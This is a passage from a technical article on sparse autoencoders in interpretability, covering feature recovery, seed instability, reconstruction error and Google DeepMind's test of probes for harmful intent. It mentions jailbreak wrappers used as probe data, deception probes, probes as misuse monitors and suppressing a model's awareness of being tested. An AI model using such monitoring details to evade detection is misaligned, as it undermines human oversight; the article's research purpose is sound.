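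The researchers also ran the four designs on *SynthSAEBench*, which does include hierarchies and correlations. With 20 active latents, the average best cosine between true and learned features was 0.64 for TopK and 0.31 to 0.44 for the others. With 100, it was 0.83 and 0.38 to 0.50. Explained variance ranged from 77% to 95%. TopK kept its lead on more realistic data, as it had in the test by Tang and colleagues. But the researchers reused the training settings from their own test, and the best SAEs that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained on the same dataset reached an average F1 of 0.88. F1 and cosine are not directly comparable, but the contrast suggests that some of the failures come from how the researchers trained the SAEs.

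TopK's lead may not carry over to language models. On real activations, TopK SAEs had no clear advantage over versions with partly random weights, and the researchers conclude that TopK's success came from the simplified setup.

Even a near-perfect cosine does not guarantee that a feature has a working latent. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained a TopK SAE on a toy model that represented 22 features well in eight dimensions. By the usual measure, the SAE recovered all 22, with cosines of at least 0.90. But for two of them, with cosines of 0.9997 and 0.9998, the matching latent fired on none of 500 inputs that contained the feature. The toy model had stored each of these features as the opposite direction of another feature, a pattern Elhage and colleagues had also observed in toy networks. The SAE had one latent for each pair, and because latents can't take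 negative values, it fired for only one of the two features. Bal's measure ignored the sign of the cosine, so it counted the other feature as recovered too. A measure that keeps the sign, like the one in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, would catch these cases. The paper's headline figure, that up to 77% of matches are inert, comes from a deliberately poor SAE, and only one of the 17 inert matches behind it had a cosine above 0.90. When Bal retrained that SAE under stricter controls, 3 of its 18 recovered features were inert. In a published SAE for GPT-2, only 7 of 83 concepts passed a looser threshold of 0.5, too few to estimate a rate, and one of those seven had a latent that never fired.

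### Which concepts are missing depends on the seed

A number called the seed determines the random weights from which an SAE starts training. If SAEs found a model's true features, changing the seed would change only the order of the latents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, varying only the seed. They matched the latents of the two SAEs with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder and matching by decoder gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case.

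Paulo and Belrose found that two SAEs with 32,768 latents on Pythia-160M shared 42% of their latents. Two SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared only 30%. They then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia and found that about 35% of the latents in any one SAE appeared in none of the other eight. This share fell slowly as they added seeds, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero.

Latents that fired rarely were the least likely to be shared, in line with the frequency rule. Latents found in only one SAE were harder to interpret on average, but not all were. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation predicted its firing well. The most similar latent in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and seemed to fire on fragments of words, often in languages other than English. Someone who had trained only the second SAE would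 have had no sign that the country-name latent was missing.

The problem seems to be less serious in a later and much larger study. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on one layer of GPT-2. A latent counted as reappearing in another run if some decoder column there had a cosine of at least 0.7 with its own. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. This criterion is looser than that of Paulo and Belrose because it ignores the encoder, and the model and dictionary also differ, so the two sets of figures do not necessarily conflict.

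Unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. To allow for this, Gerasimov and colleagues switched off four unstable latents for every stable one, but this still harmed reconstruction and next-token prediction much less than switching off the stable ones. Explanations of unstable latents also tended to be about surface details, and 39% contained the word "substring", compared with 11% for stable ones. By these measures, most of what varies between runs matters little to the model. But these measures are averages over ordinary text, so a latent for a rare but important concept would barely affect them.

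The researchers also found that unstable latents from different runs occupy much the same region of the activation space, which suggests that the SAEs capture the same information but divide it among latents differently. They reproduced the effect with synthetic data in 32 dimensions, where 80 features had directions of their own and another 20 lay in a single plane. The 80 reappeared in nearly every run, while the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the SAEs did recover the plane. If a group of related concepts shares only a few dimensions in this way, a concept may have no latent in most runs even though every SAE represents the group as a whole. The experiment shows that this mechanism can cause instability, but not how much of the instability in real SAEs it explains.

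Longer training lowered the share of unstable latents in the GPT-2 SAEs until it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. Allowing more active latents raised the share from 5% at an L0 of 32 to 12% at 80, and Paulo and Belrose saw the same trend on Pythia. Raising L0 to reduce feature mixing may therefore make a dictionary less reproducible.

Stability also depends on the SAE's design. Under 1% of the latents in ReLU SAEs were unstable, although they reconstructed the activations less well. This probably explains why Leask and colleagues matched 94% of latents between SAEs of the same size, since earlier studies that reported such high figures for GPT-2 had used ReLU SAEs. But stable latents aren't necessarily correct. ReLU SAEs were far worse than TopK SAEs at recovering true features in Tang and colleagues' synthetic test.

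Comparisons within Gemma Scope provide little evidence about variation between random seeds. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that it had used the same seed for every SAE in the collection.

### How the amount of training data changes the latents

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, varied the amount of training data instead of the seed. They compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million, using the strict criterion for shared latents. For dictionaries on Gemma 2 2B, the share of latents that matched the reference was:

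| Training tokens | BatchTopK | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

By 25 million tokens, the SAEs reconstructed the activations almost as well as the reference. Single latents detected the concepts in SAEBench about as accurately at every training budget, and sometimes more so with less data. So two dictionaries can score nearly the same on a test of known concepts while having few latents in common.

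Those test concepts are common ones, such as professions, languages and news topics. A concept that appears once in a million tokens would occur about five times in the smallest training set and 500 times in the largest, and the benchmark would not detect the loss of that concept's latent.

Even the low figures in the table may overstate the overlap. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues list, the matched latents have the same position in both dictionaries. In a dictionary with thousands of latents, that would be very unlikely unless both SAEs started from the same random weights. The overlap could be even lower if the SAEs differed in seed as well as in amount of data.

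One possible reason the starting weights have this influence is that latents may stay close to them while the loss is falling fastest. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* describes a JumpReLU SAE on Gemma 2 2B that explained 80% of the variance after 5% of its training, compared with 86% at the end. At the 5% point, most decoder columns still pointed close to their random starting directions. What happens later in training is less clear.

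Templeton and colleagues report one dictionary of each size, so their results on London boroughs don't show whether another seed would have missed the same ones. If each borough had an independent 60% chance of getting a latent in each run, two runs together would cover 84% of the boroughs on average, and three would cover 94%. If the same 13 boroughs were missing every time, extra runs wouldn't recover any more. The seed studies suggest that common concepts get a latent in nearly every run, while rare ones get one in some runs but not others.

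### What the reconstruction leaves out

If no latent or combination of latents represents a concept, the concept's contribution to the activation x stays in the reconstruction error, e = x − x̂. In Claude 3 Sonnet, this error accounted for up to 35% of the variance.

A missing feature should leave a recognisable trace there. Suppose a feature with direction w, of length 1, is present at strength a, and w is nearly perpendicular to everything else that is active. Then a is approximately w · x, and the error contains

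$$a\,w \approx (w \cdot x)\,w$$

This is a linear function of the activation, so a linear map should be able to predict more of the error when more features are missing.

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) fitted such maps for published SAEs on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted each map on 150,000 activations and tested it on another 97,000. The maps predicted 15% to 72% of the variance in the error, typically about half. They predicted less for wider dictionaries and for those with a higher L0, as expected if these dictionaries miss fewer features. Engels et al. also checked that the maps were not simply undoing shrinkage.

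Wider SAEs also had trouble with mostly the same tokens as narrower ones. Engels and colleagues could predict the size of a wider SAE's error on a token fairly well by multiplying a narrower SAE's error by a constant, although the prediction got worse as the difference in width grew. The gaps in narrow SAEs are therefore a rough guide to where wider ones will fail.

To estimate how much of the error more latents could remove, Engels and colleagues divided it into three parts:

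- **Absent features** are the part that shrinks as dictionaries get wider.
- **Linear error** is the part that a linear map can predict but that, if current trends continue, would remain even in very wide dictionaries.
- **Nonlinear error** is the part that no linear map predicts. In the middle layers they studied, it stayed about the same at a fixed L0, however wide the dictionary was.

The nonlinear part of the error seems to differ in kind from the linear part. When the researchers trained new SAEs on each part separately, the one trained on the nonlinear part reconstructed its data less well and had less interpretable latents. This suggests that the nonlinear part contains fewer features that a larger SAE could still learn. It still damaged the model's predictions, roughly in proportion to its size.

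Gao and colleagues had found that reconstruction error falls towards a floor above zero as SAEs get wider, and the three-way split is a proposal for what makes up that floor. It depends on extrapolating from dictionaries with at most about a million latents, and the label "absent features" is an interpretation of a trend, not a count of concepts. If the split is right, wider dictionaries will recover more of the missing concepts but will never account for the whole activation. The split also cannot show where a particular concept ended up. To find out for a borough without a latent, a researcher would have to train a probe on the original activations and then apply it to the reconstruction and the error separately.

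## Google DeepMind's test on harmful intent

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that a linear probe on a chat model's activations could tell requests with harmful intent from harmless ones almost perfectly, even on kinds of prompt that were not in the probe's training data. Probes that used SAE latents did worse on those prompts, although the team had predicted they would do better. Partly because of this result, the team cut back its research on SAEs.

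### Why a sparse probe might have generalised better

The team had no list of true features to check SAEs against, so it looked for a practical task on which to compare them with simpler methods. The task had to have an objective score and matter to people for reasons unrelated to interpretability. The researchers reasoned that if SAEs were a large step forward, they should already beat the alternatives on some such task, or at least come close.

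Smith and colleagues chose an out-of-distribution (OOD) test, in which a classifier is trained on one kind of data and tested on another. They distinguish three kinds of pattern that a probe can learn: noise, which holds only in the training examples; spurious correlations, which hold for any example from the same sources but not elsewhere; and the true signal, which holds everywhere. In an early version of the team's data, for instance, some harmless prompts were questions, but all the harmful ones were instructions. A probe could do well on new prompts from the same sources by treating every question as harmless, and then fail on a harmful question from another source.

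An ordinary linear probe, which the team calls dense, can combine many weak cues from across the activations, including spurious ones. A sparse probe can use only a few SAE latents. The team assumed that harmful intent was a fairly simple combination of basic concepts, such as danger and violence, and that the SAE would have one latent or a small group of latents for each. If so, a sparse probe would have to rely on the most important concepts, with little room for spurious cues.

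### The prompts

A prompt counted as harmful if the user was asking for something harmful or for help in causing harm, regardless of how the model answered. A harmful request still counted as harmful even if it included a jailbreak, which is text meant to get around a model's safety training, and the jailbreak worked.

| Set | Prompts | Sources | Jailbreak wrappers | Harmless rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
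| Training | 4,046 | HarmBench and Alpaca | four | two |
| Validation | 1,014 | same as training | same four | same two |
| OOD | 3,850 | AdvBench, a benchmark of over-refusal, internal chat data | two others | two others |

HarmBench and AdvBench are collections of harmful requests, and Alpaca is a set of ordinary instructions. The over-refusal benchmark contains harmless prompts that sound toxic, which chat models often refuse by mistake.

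The wrappers made harmful prompts harder to recognise. Most were role-play framings, and one was a machine-generated string of characters. The rewordings left a harmful text in the prompt but asked for a harmless operation on it, such as counting its words, so a detector of harmful vocabulary would misclassify these prompts. Where the researchers had wrappers of different strengths, they put the weaker ones in the training set to make the OOD test harder.

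### The model and its SAEs

The team probed the residual stream of Gemma 2 9B IT, the chat version of Google's open model with 9 billion parameters, at layer 20, where results were most reliable. To get a single score for each prompt, the researchers tried two methods. They either took each unit's highest activation across all the prompt's tokens or used the activations at the marker that closes the user's turn. Taking the highest activation worked slightly better. The researchers suspect the difference was small because the model itself gathers information about harm at that marker.

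The Gemma Scope SAEs for this model were trained on its activations on general text formatted as user prompts, not on its own conversations. After disappointing early results, the team worried that these SAEs lacked features specific to chat. It used chat data both to train new SAEs from scratch and to finetune existing ones, meaning to train them further. Both approaches improved the probes by about the same amount, so the team used finetuned SAEs for its main results.

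### Two ways of probing through an SAE

A k-sparse probe computes a score from a set S of k latents, with a weight w for each:

$$s(x) = b + \sum_{i \in S} w_i\, f_i(x)$$

Smith and colleagues tried single latents and sets of 2 to 50 latents. They selected the latents either by the difference in average activation between harmful and harmless prompts or by a regression that pushes most weights to zero. The two methods gave similar results.

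They also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation. If v is the probe's direction and dᵢ is the decoder column of latent i, its score is

$$s(x) = b + v \cdot \hat{x} = b' + \sum_{i=1}^{M} (v \cdot d_i)\, f_i(x)$$

This probe tests whether the SAE has kept the information. It can draw on every latent in the dictionary, but it cannot weight them independently. It has little practical use, since anyone who has the reconstruction also has the original activation.

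### What the probes scored

The dense probe was close to perfect on all three sets. The other two rows show how much AUROC a probe lost when it read the reconstruction instead of the original activation:

| | Training | Held out, same sources | OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC of the dense probe | 1.0 | 1.0 | about 0.999 |
| Loss with the Gemma Scope SAE | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Loss with the finetuned SAE | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

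The training score means little by itself, because activations in this model have 3,584 dimensions and a linear classifier can usually fit even random labels if it has fewer than twice as many examples as dimensions. The other two scores are the main evidence that a single direction in the activations carries information about harmful intent.

The dense probe has an AUROC of 0.999, which means it scores the harmless prompt above the harmful one in about one of every 1,000 pairs. The out-of-distribution figure is nearly 50 in 1,000 for the probe on the Gemma Scope reconstruction and about 40 for the finetuned SAE. On new prompts from the training sources, the drop in performance was negligible, so a researcher who tested only on those would have concluded that the reconstruction was as good as the original.

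Single latents from the original Gemma Scope SAEs did much worse than the dense probe and could not fit even the training set. Finetuning the SAEs helped considerably, and in some cases the best single latent came close to the dense probe on the OOD set.

The report gives two figures for how many latents are enough to match the dense probe on familiar prompts. Its introduction says about 20 are needed to fit the training set, while its results section says five or more close most of the gap, leaving a small difference. The figures are compatible if going from five latents to about 20 removes nearly all of that difference.

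Using more latents did not solve the out-of-distribution problem. The k-sparse probes were nearly perfect on familiar prompts but transferred distinctly worse than the dense probe, the opposite of what the team had predicted for good SAEs. Smith and colleagues estimate that finetuning on chat data closed about half the gap overall. That finetuning, however, recovered only about a fifth of what the reconstruction had lost (0.009 of 0.048). It may therefore have done more to concentrate information about harm in a few latents than to preserve information the SAE had been discarding, though the two estimates aren't strictly comparable.

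The team also added the probe's training prompts to the finetuning data, which made no significant difference. In Claude 3 Sonnet, concepts that were rare in the training text tended to lack a latent. If rarity had been the main problem here, the extra prompts should have helped. However, the finetuning was short, and the results were noisy enough to hide a small effect.

A probe with a high AUROC still needs a threshold before it can be used as a filter. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested probes for harmful requests in four families of models. On an independent set of prompts, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful, and a threshold chosen on one dataset did not suit another. The DeepMind probe ranked prompts of this kind well, but a threshold chosen on its training data might not separate them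 from harmful ones.

### How SAE latents improved the dense probe

SAEs did help the team find the flaws in its own data. When the researchers inspected the latents that best separated HarmBench from Alpaca, they found that one of the best responded to question marks, and so learned that only Alpaca contained questions. They also found other formatting differences, such as prompts that ended in brackets, and removed them before the final comparison.

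The dense probe also benefited from the cleaning. Without it, the probe would presumably have learned the same cues and generalised less well, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to SAEs, though it is hard to know how unfair. Smith and colleagues doubt that they would have noticed the question marks using only linear probes, but they also think other methods could have found them. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found similar flaws using such methods.

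### Four explanations

Smith and colleagues offer four possible reasons for the poor transfer of the sparse probes:

- Harmful intent may not be a simple function of a few basic concepts. In that case, a sparse probe could fail even if every latent matched one of the model's concepts exactly.
- It may be a simple function of such concepts, but the SAE's latents represent them uncleanly.
- Some of the directions that matter may be missing from the dictionary, so the probe has to approximate them with the latents it has.
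- The dictionary may represent spurious cues just as well as the real ones. A limit on the number of latents then gives a probe no reason to prefer the real ones.

They suspect a mixture of these. Unclean latents and missing directions would be faults in current SAEs that better training might fix. If even a perfect SAE's latents could not express harmful intent simply, the problem is deeper, because harmful intent is the kind of concept people want SAEs to isolate. Harmful intent could also be a vague concept that depends on the labeler's values, but then it is surprising that the dense probe worked so well on prompts from entirely different sources.

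If spurious latents were the problem, researchers could remove them by hand before training a sparse probe. The team had already, in effect, done some of this by cleaning the data.

### How to tell the explanations apart

The probe on the reconstruction can use every latent, so it should not perform worse just because harmful intent depends on many of them. Absorption and splitting need not harm it either, since in the worked example with "short", the general latent had a gap but the reconstruction was exact. The OOD loss of 0.048 therefore suggests that some relevant directions are missing or badly reconstructed, and Smith and colleagues take it as a sign that SAEs discard relevant information.

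Another possibility is that the information survives in the reconstruction but the probe learned the wrong direction from its training prompts. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) found a similar case with deception probes in Llama 3.1 8B. They trained on role-played deception and tested on three other datasets. On the two hardest, the dense probe's AUROC was only 0.71 and 0.61. They then reduced the activations to 100 principal components, the directions along which the training activations varied most, and trained new probes on the test datasets. These reached 0.87 to 0.95 on held-out examples, so the reduced activations still contained the information, but the original probe had not learned a direction that transferred.

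Researchers could run the same check for harmful intent by training a probe on the SAE's reconstructions of some OOD prompts and testing it on the rest. A score near 0.999 would mean the SAE had kept the information. They could also apply the original dense probe to the reconstruction error alone, as for a borough without a latent. If the probe's output is higher for harmful OOD prompts than for harmless ones, part of the signal is in the error.

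Another experiment by Yoo and Skapars shows how to test for spurious latents. They used labels from a test dataset to choose a small set of principal components, but fitted the probe's weights only on the role-play data. With about 15 components, AUROC on the two hard datasets rose to 0.93 and 0.83. The components that the original probe had relied on most did no better than the full activations. If researchers did the same with SAE latents and found 20 that transferred well, the dictionary would contain what a sparse probe needs, and the problem would be how the probe chose its latents. If the best 20 failed, the cause would be the latents themselves or the complexity of the concept.

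Telling those two explanations apart would require reading the prompts that the sparse probe gets wrong. If it misses clearly harmful requests about one topic while a narrower latent fires on them, absorption is the likely cause. If most of the errors are on prompts that people would disagree about, the concept is probably vague.

### Whether a perfect SAE would have passed

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected that sparse probing doesn't test how well an SAE decomposes activations. Even if an SAE broke activations into understandable latents with nothing missing, he would not necessarily expect sparse probes on them to generalise much better than dense ones. He thought the experiment tested the more general idea that classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts. He considered the arguments for this idea fairly weak to begin with, and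 saw its failure as evidence more about the limits of interpretability than about SAEs.

Even a perfect SAE could do worse than the dense probe on this test. If harmful intent is the sum of several hundred small contributions, each with its own latent, a probe that can use only 20 latents will miss most of the sum. The dense probe also scored 0.999, so a sparse probe could realistically do no better than match it.

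Marks would accept a different experiment as fair, where people use their understanding of the latents to decide which ones a classifier may use. He and his co-authors had done this in earlier work with a classifier that was meant to identify people's professions from short biographies but had partly learned to rely on gender. They removed the gender-related latents without needing data that separated gender from profession. He concedes that deleting gendered words from the text also works well, so the task was easier than it seemed.

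The deception study supports him on this point. Yoo and Skapars had a language model read descriptions of the 100 components and, without any test data, select the 19 most likely to generalise. Using those 19 raised AUROC from 0.71 to 0.88 on one of the hard datasets and from 0.61 to 0.66 on the other. The 19 components with the most variance did clearly worse on both, so the improvement came from the interpretations rather than from using few directions. But these were principal components, and SAE latents might behave differently.

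Sparse probes do sometimes outperform dense ones. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* that a sparse probe built on refusal-related latents transferred better to unfamiliar adversarial prompts than a dense probe did.

However, the objection doesn't apply to the probe on the reconstruction. A perfect SAE would reproduce every activation exactly, so a probe on its output would match the dense probe, and any loss there comes from the SAE. Marks himself counts poor reconstruction among the limitations that should lower people's opinion of SAEs in particular.

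Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, replied to Marks that the size of the gap mattered. He would have been happy with SAE probes that were slightly worse than dense ones. He took a large gap to mean that the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts, either because harmful intent is not a real concept in the model or because the SAEs were bad. He argued that detecting harmful intent is a fair test if people are to justify SAEs by their usefulness. He added that the team disagreed about how much weight to give this one experiment.

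Nanda's reply is most convincing for the original Gemma Scope SAEs, whose single latents were far behind, and less so for the finetuned ones, whose best latents sometimes came close. The two men were also partly answering different questions. For catching harmful requests, the dense probe is better whether the fault lies in the dictionary or in the idea of sparse probing. But that distinction is central to whether the dictionary contains the model's concepts, and the sparse probe results alone aren't enough to settle it.

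### A slightly different concept of harm

Another commenter in the thread where Marks posted this exchange questioned whether the labels were the right standard. A linear probe trained on clean labels should find the best direction for the labellers' concept. An SAE has no access to the labels and is supposed to find the concepts the model uses. The model's version of harmful intent, which the commenter called "schmarmful intent", might be slightly different from the labellers'. An SAE with a perfect latent for the model's version would score worse than the dense probe on the labellers' data, even though interpretability researchers should care more about the model's version.

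The commenter imagines a correlation of 0.98 between the model's version of harmful intent and the labellers' version. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, the two versions would disagree on about 1% of prompts. A latent that detected the model's version without error would get an AUROC of about 0.99 on the labellers' data, compared with the dense probe's 0.999, so a mismatch this small can explain only a small gap. The mismatch could be larger on the OOD set, though, because the researchers filled it with prompts that look harmful but aren't, and the reverse.

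The commenter suggested a better test would be to use the latents to predict what the model will do, such as whether it will refuse a request. This would not depend on anyone's definition of harm, but it would not explain the loss from reconstruction. The original activations contain a direction that matches the labellers' concept almost perfectly, whether or not the model uses it, and an accurate reconstruction would have preserved that direction.

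### What the team decided

In April 2024, the Google DeepMind team said its main goals were to scale SAEs to larger models and to do more basic science on them. Eleven months later, Smith and colleagues announced that the team was deprioritizing fundamental SAE research for now. They thought that SAEs were unlikely to transform interpretability soon and might never do so, and that the field had probably invested too much in them.

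The harmful-intent result was only one reason. Other groups had reported disappointing results when they used SAEs to steer models or make them forget information. Problems such as absorption, missing features and low sensitivity had also been accumulating, and the few clear successes involved rather niche tasks. Smith and colleagues still expected SAEs to be useful for exploring puzzling behaviour in models, and they recommended that further research focus on specific known flaws instead of better reconstruction at a given sparsity.

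The team has since kept to this position. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), they wrote that they had made significant tactical errors in 2024 by measuring progress through reconstruction and sparsity, and that their prediction about sparse probes seemed to have been largely false. They noted one partial exception, a study in which SAEs seemed better for classifiers that detect personal information, although they did worse on English-only data.

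In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from the same month, Nanda (2025) said that SAEs are good at suggesting unexpected hypotheses, but that simpler methods beat them at detecting or manipulating a concept researchers can already name. One of his examples is a model's awareness that it is being tested. Anthropic suppressed this awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 by subtracting the difference between the model's activations on two contrasting prompts. According to Google DeepMind, SAEs did no better.

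Google DeepMind researchers have also continued to work on probes as monitors. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes probes as a way to detect misuse with little extra compute, because they reuse activations the model has already produced and don't need a second language model to read the text.

Google DeepMind continued to release SAEs. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, also from December 2025, introduced SAEs for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, up to the largest, with 27 billion parameters. For the chat versions, the team followed its own recommendation from March, taking SAEs trained on general text and training them further on the model's own conversations. The release also uses a Matryoshka loss, partly to reduce absorption. In the accompanying paper, McDougall and colleagues write that they are less excited than before about research into new SAE designs and more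 interested in using SAEs to debug strange behaviour. The open problems they list include how much SAEs miss and how much this matters in practice. They also invite other researchers to find practical tasks for comparing SAEs with simple baselines.

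## Comparisons with probes across many known concepts

Harmful intent may be an unusually hard concept for an SAE. Kantamneni and colleagues, including Rajamanoharan and Nanda from the DeepMind team, compared SAE probes with ordinary ones on 113 labelled datasets. On average, adding SAE probes to the simpler methods did not improve results. Some of the shortfall comes from the dictionaries and some from how researchers choose latents and baselines.

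### The test on 113 datasets

Each dataset consists of texts with yes-or-no labels, such as whether a headline ran on the front page, whether an athlete plays basketball, or whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers ran Gemma 2 9B on the texts and took the layer 20 activations at the last token. They fitted k-sparse probes on 16 or 128 SAE latents, ranking the latents using SAEBench's method. The SAEs were Gemma Scope dictionaries with about 16,000, 131,000 and a million latents.

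The five baselines all used the original activations. They were logistic regression, regression on principal components, a nearest-neighbour method that copies the labels of similar examples, an ensemble of decision trees, and a small neural network.

With so many probes, one will look good on the test data by luck. To avoid this, the researchers asked what someone would gain by adding SAE probes to the methods they already had, a test they call the "quiver of arrows". They picked the method with the highest AUROC on validation data and recorded its AUROC on separate test data, once with only the baselines available and once with the SAE probes added:

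$$\Delta = \text{AUROC}_{\text{test}}(\text{pick with SAE probes}) - \text{AUROC}_{\text{test}}(\text{pick without them})$$

The difference can be negative. If an SAE probe does best on the validation data but scores 0.88 on the test data, where the best baseline would have scored 0.90, adding the SAE probe lowers the test score by 0.02.

With balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, this procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average test performance fell slightly. The researchers had expected this, because an SAE discards some information and a dense probe has enough data to learn the right direction. They thought that SAE probes would help under harder conditions:

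| Condition | What varied | Average effect of SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | no gain |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% of examples positive | no gain |
| Label noise | up to half the training labels flipped | worse than logistic regression |
| Changed inputs | eight datasets with translated or altered test texts | worse than logistic regression |

The validation data would have been misleading for the last two conditions, so the researchers compared a single SAE probe directly with logistic regression. They repeated the standard condition and the first three conditions on Llama 3.1 8B and again found no advantage for SAE probes.

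These results reversed the team's earlier findings. *SAE Probing* (2024), a blog post by Kantamneni and Engels on more than 60 datasets, had reported that SAE probes beat the baselines in 27% of cases, and in 35% when there were fewer than 34 training examples. With very noisy labels, they won on more than 60% of datasets. But a win rate doesn't measure the size of wins and losses, and with little data the SAE probes also lost by the widest margins. With noisy labels, the clearest wins were on tasks that involved detecting a particular phrase in the text. Such tasks make up 21 of the 113 datasets in the later paper.

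The post also found that whether any single latent could do the task alone roughly predicted how well an SAE probe would do compared with the baselines. This suggests that SAE probes fall behind mainly on concepts without a dedicated latent. The later paper found that scores on almost every dataset kept rising, usually smoothly, as the probe used more latents. A smooth rise fits better with information spread thinly over many latents than with a split between two or three, which would produce a jump. However, a probe with more latents also has more ways to fit the data.

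### "Living room" in English and French

One of the phrase tasks is to detect whether "living room" appears in a sentence. The dictionary with 131,000 latents has a latent for this phrase, number 122774, whose automatic description mentions living rooms and parlours. Its AUROC was 0.99 on English sentences but fell to 0.64 when Kantamneni and colleagues translated the test sentences into French.

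If a latent fires on a share r of the true cases and never fires wrongly, its AUROC is

$$r + \frac{1-r}{2} = \frac{1+r}{2}$$

By this formula, 0.99 corresponds to a recall of 98% and 0.64 to a recall of 28%. The 28% figure may be too high. When the researchers translated "living room" into 15 languages, the latent fired more strongly on the English phrase than on any translation, and not at all on the French one. A latent for laboratory equipment scored 0.65 on the same French test, so the test sentences probably contain some quirk that raises the scores of unrelated latents.

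One possible explanation for Google DeepMind's result was that sparse probes relied on spurious cues. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this by having a language model rank a probe's eight latents by how relevant their descriptions were, then dropping the least relevant ones. Keeping only the "living room" latent raised the AUROC on French by 0.024. Pruning raised the AUROC by 0.052 on a second task and didn't help on a third, recognising politicians. The "living room" latent's own AUROC fell by 0.35 between English and French, so spurious latents can explain only a small part of the drop.

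In a similar case from the blog post, a latent for "control group" detected the phrase perfectly in English but did not fire on its Spanish, German or French translations. Kantamneni and Engels attribute this to the Gemma SAEs having been trained mostly on English text. A latent can fire on several languages, as Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge latent did.

The failure on French shows that this latent is narrower than its label, but not that it is a bad latent or that the dictionary lacks the rest of the concept. The dictionary might have a separate latent for the French phrase. The SAE probe could not have used that latent, because the researchers chose latents using English sentences, on which it would not have activated.

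### Different latents for the same concept

Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, looked for other latents that a probe's training data might have hidden. They studied answerability, meaning whether a prompt contains enough information to answer its question. Using 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a collection of passages with questions, they searched for the best single latents in Gemma Scope SAEs with 131,000 latents for the chat version of Gemma 2. At layer 31, the best latents were right about 80% of the time on new SQuAD questions, compared with about 90% for a linear probe.

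They then tested the same latents and probe on four other kinds of question. One set had short passages in the style of SQuAD, and another had yes-or-no questions. A third had equations, some containing a letter whose value the prompt never gives. The last had questions about the age of either a well-known actor or a person with an invented name.

Neither the probe nor the sparse autoencoder latents transferred reliably to new datasets. Both did well on the equations at layer 31 but much worse at layer 20. A few latents matched the probe on the short passages, and some did well on the celebrity questions, where the probe did badly. The top latents did badly on the yes-or-no questions. The probe's results on the new datasets also changed a lot when the researchers trained it on a different sample of SQuAD questions.

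Heindrich and colleagues searched for latents on each dataset separately and found one with an accuracy above 80% every time. However, the latents that worked well at layer 20 for yes-or-no questions, equations and celebrities were not the ones found using SQuAD. Combining up to five latents improved accuracy on SQuAD but not on the other datasets. The researchers suggest feature splitting and the SAE's training objective as likely causes.

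The splitting explanation depends on the model having a general answerability feature, which the experiment does not establish. Knowing an actor's age and noticing an undefined letter may have little in common inside the model. The linear probe's failures also suggest this, since a probe trained on SQuAD should have transferred better if one direction covered all five datasets. Answerability is therefore a weaker example of a missed concept than harmful intent, where the dense probe scored almost perfectly on unfamiliar prompts.

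### A latent that outperformed the probe

Kantamneni and colleagues also found a case where a single latent did better than a trained probe on CoLA, a widely used dataset of sentences labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical. Latent 369585, in the million-latent dictionary, seems to fire on ungrammatical text and had an AUROC of 0.76. Many of its apparent errors were sentences such as "An example of these substances be tobacco", which CoLA labels as grammatical.

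To check CoLA's labels, the researchers had three language models judge 1,000 sentences and used the majority vote as the new label. The new labels disagreed with CoLA's on 25% of the sentences. The researchers then compared the latent with two probes trained on CoLA's labels: a 128-latent SAE probe and a logistic regression on the original activations. All three were about equally accurate on the new labels overall. Where the new and old labels differed, the latent did best and the logistic regression did much worse than either SAE method.

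A latent has an advantage on the mislabelled sentences because its weights don't depend on CoLA's labels, while the logistic regression was trained on the wrong labels too. But if overall accuracy is equal and a quarter of the sentences are mislabelled, the latent must lose about one point on the rest for every three it gains on them. The new labels may also be unreliable, because the prompt in the earlier blog post asked the models to check punctuation as well as grammar, and Kantamneni and Engels note that the results depended on the prompt's wording.

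The result still shows that an SAE can contain a latent for an abstract concept that is useful when labels are poor. But SAE probes had no advantage in the broader test, where the researchers flipped labels at random. The latent also wasn't necessary for finding the labelling errors. Of the sentences labelled grammatical that the logistic regression most confidently called ungrammatical, most were in fact ungrammatical.

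### Biology misuse and the choice of baseline

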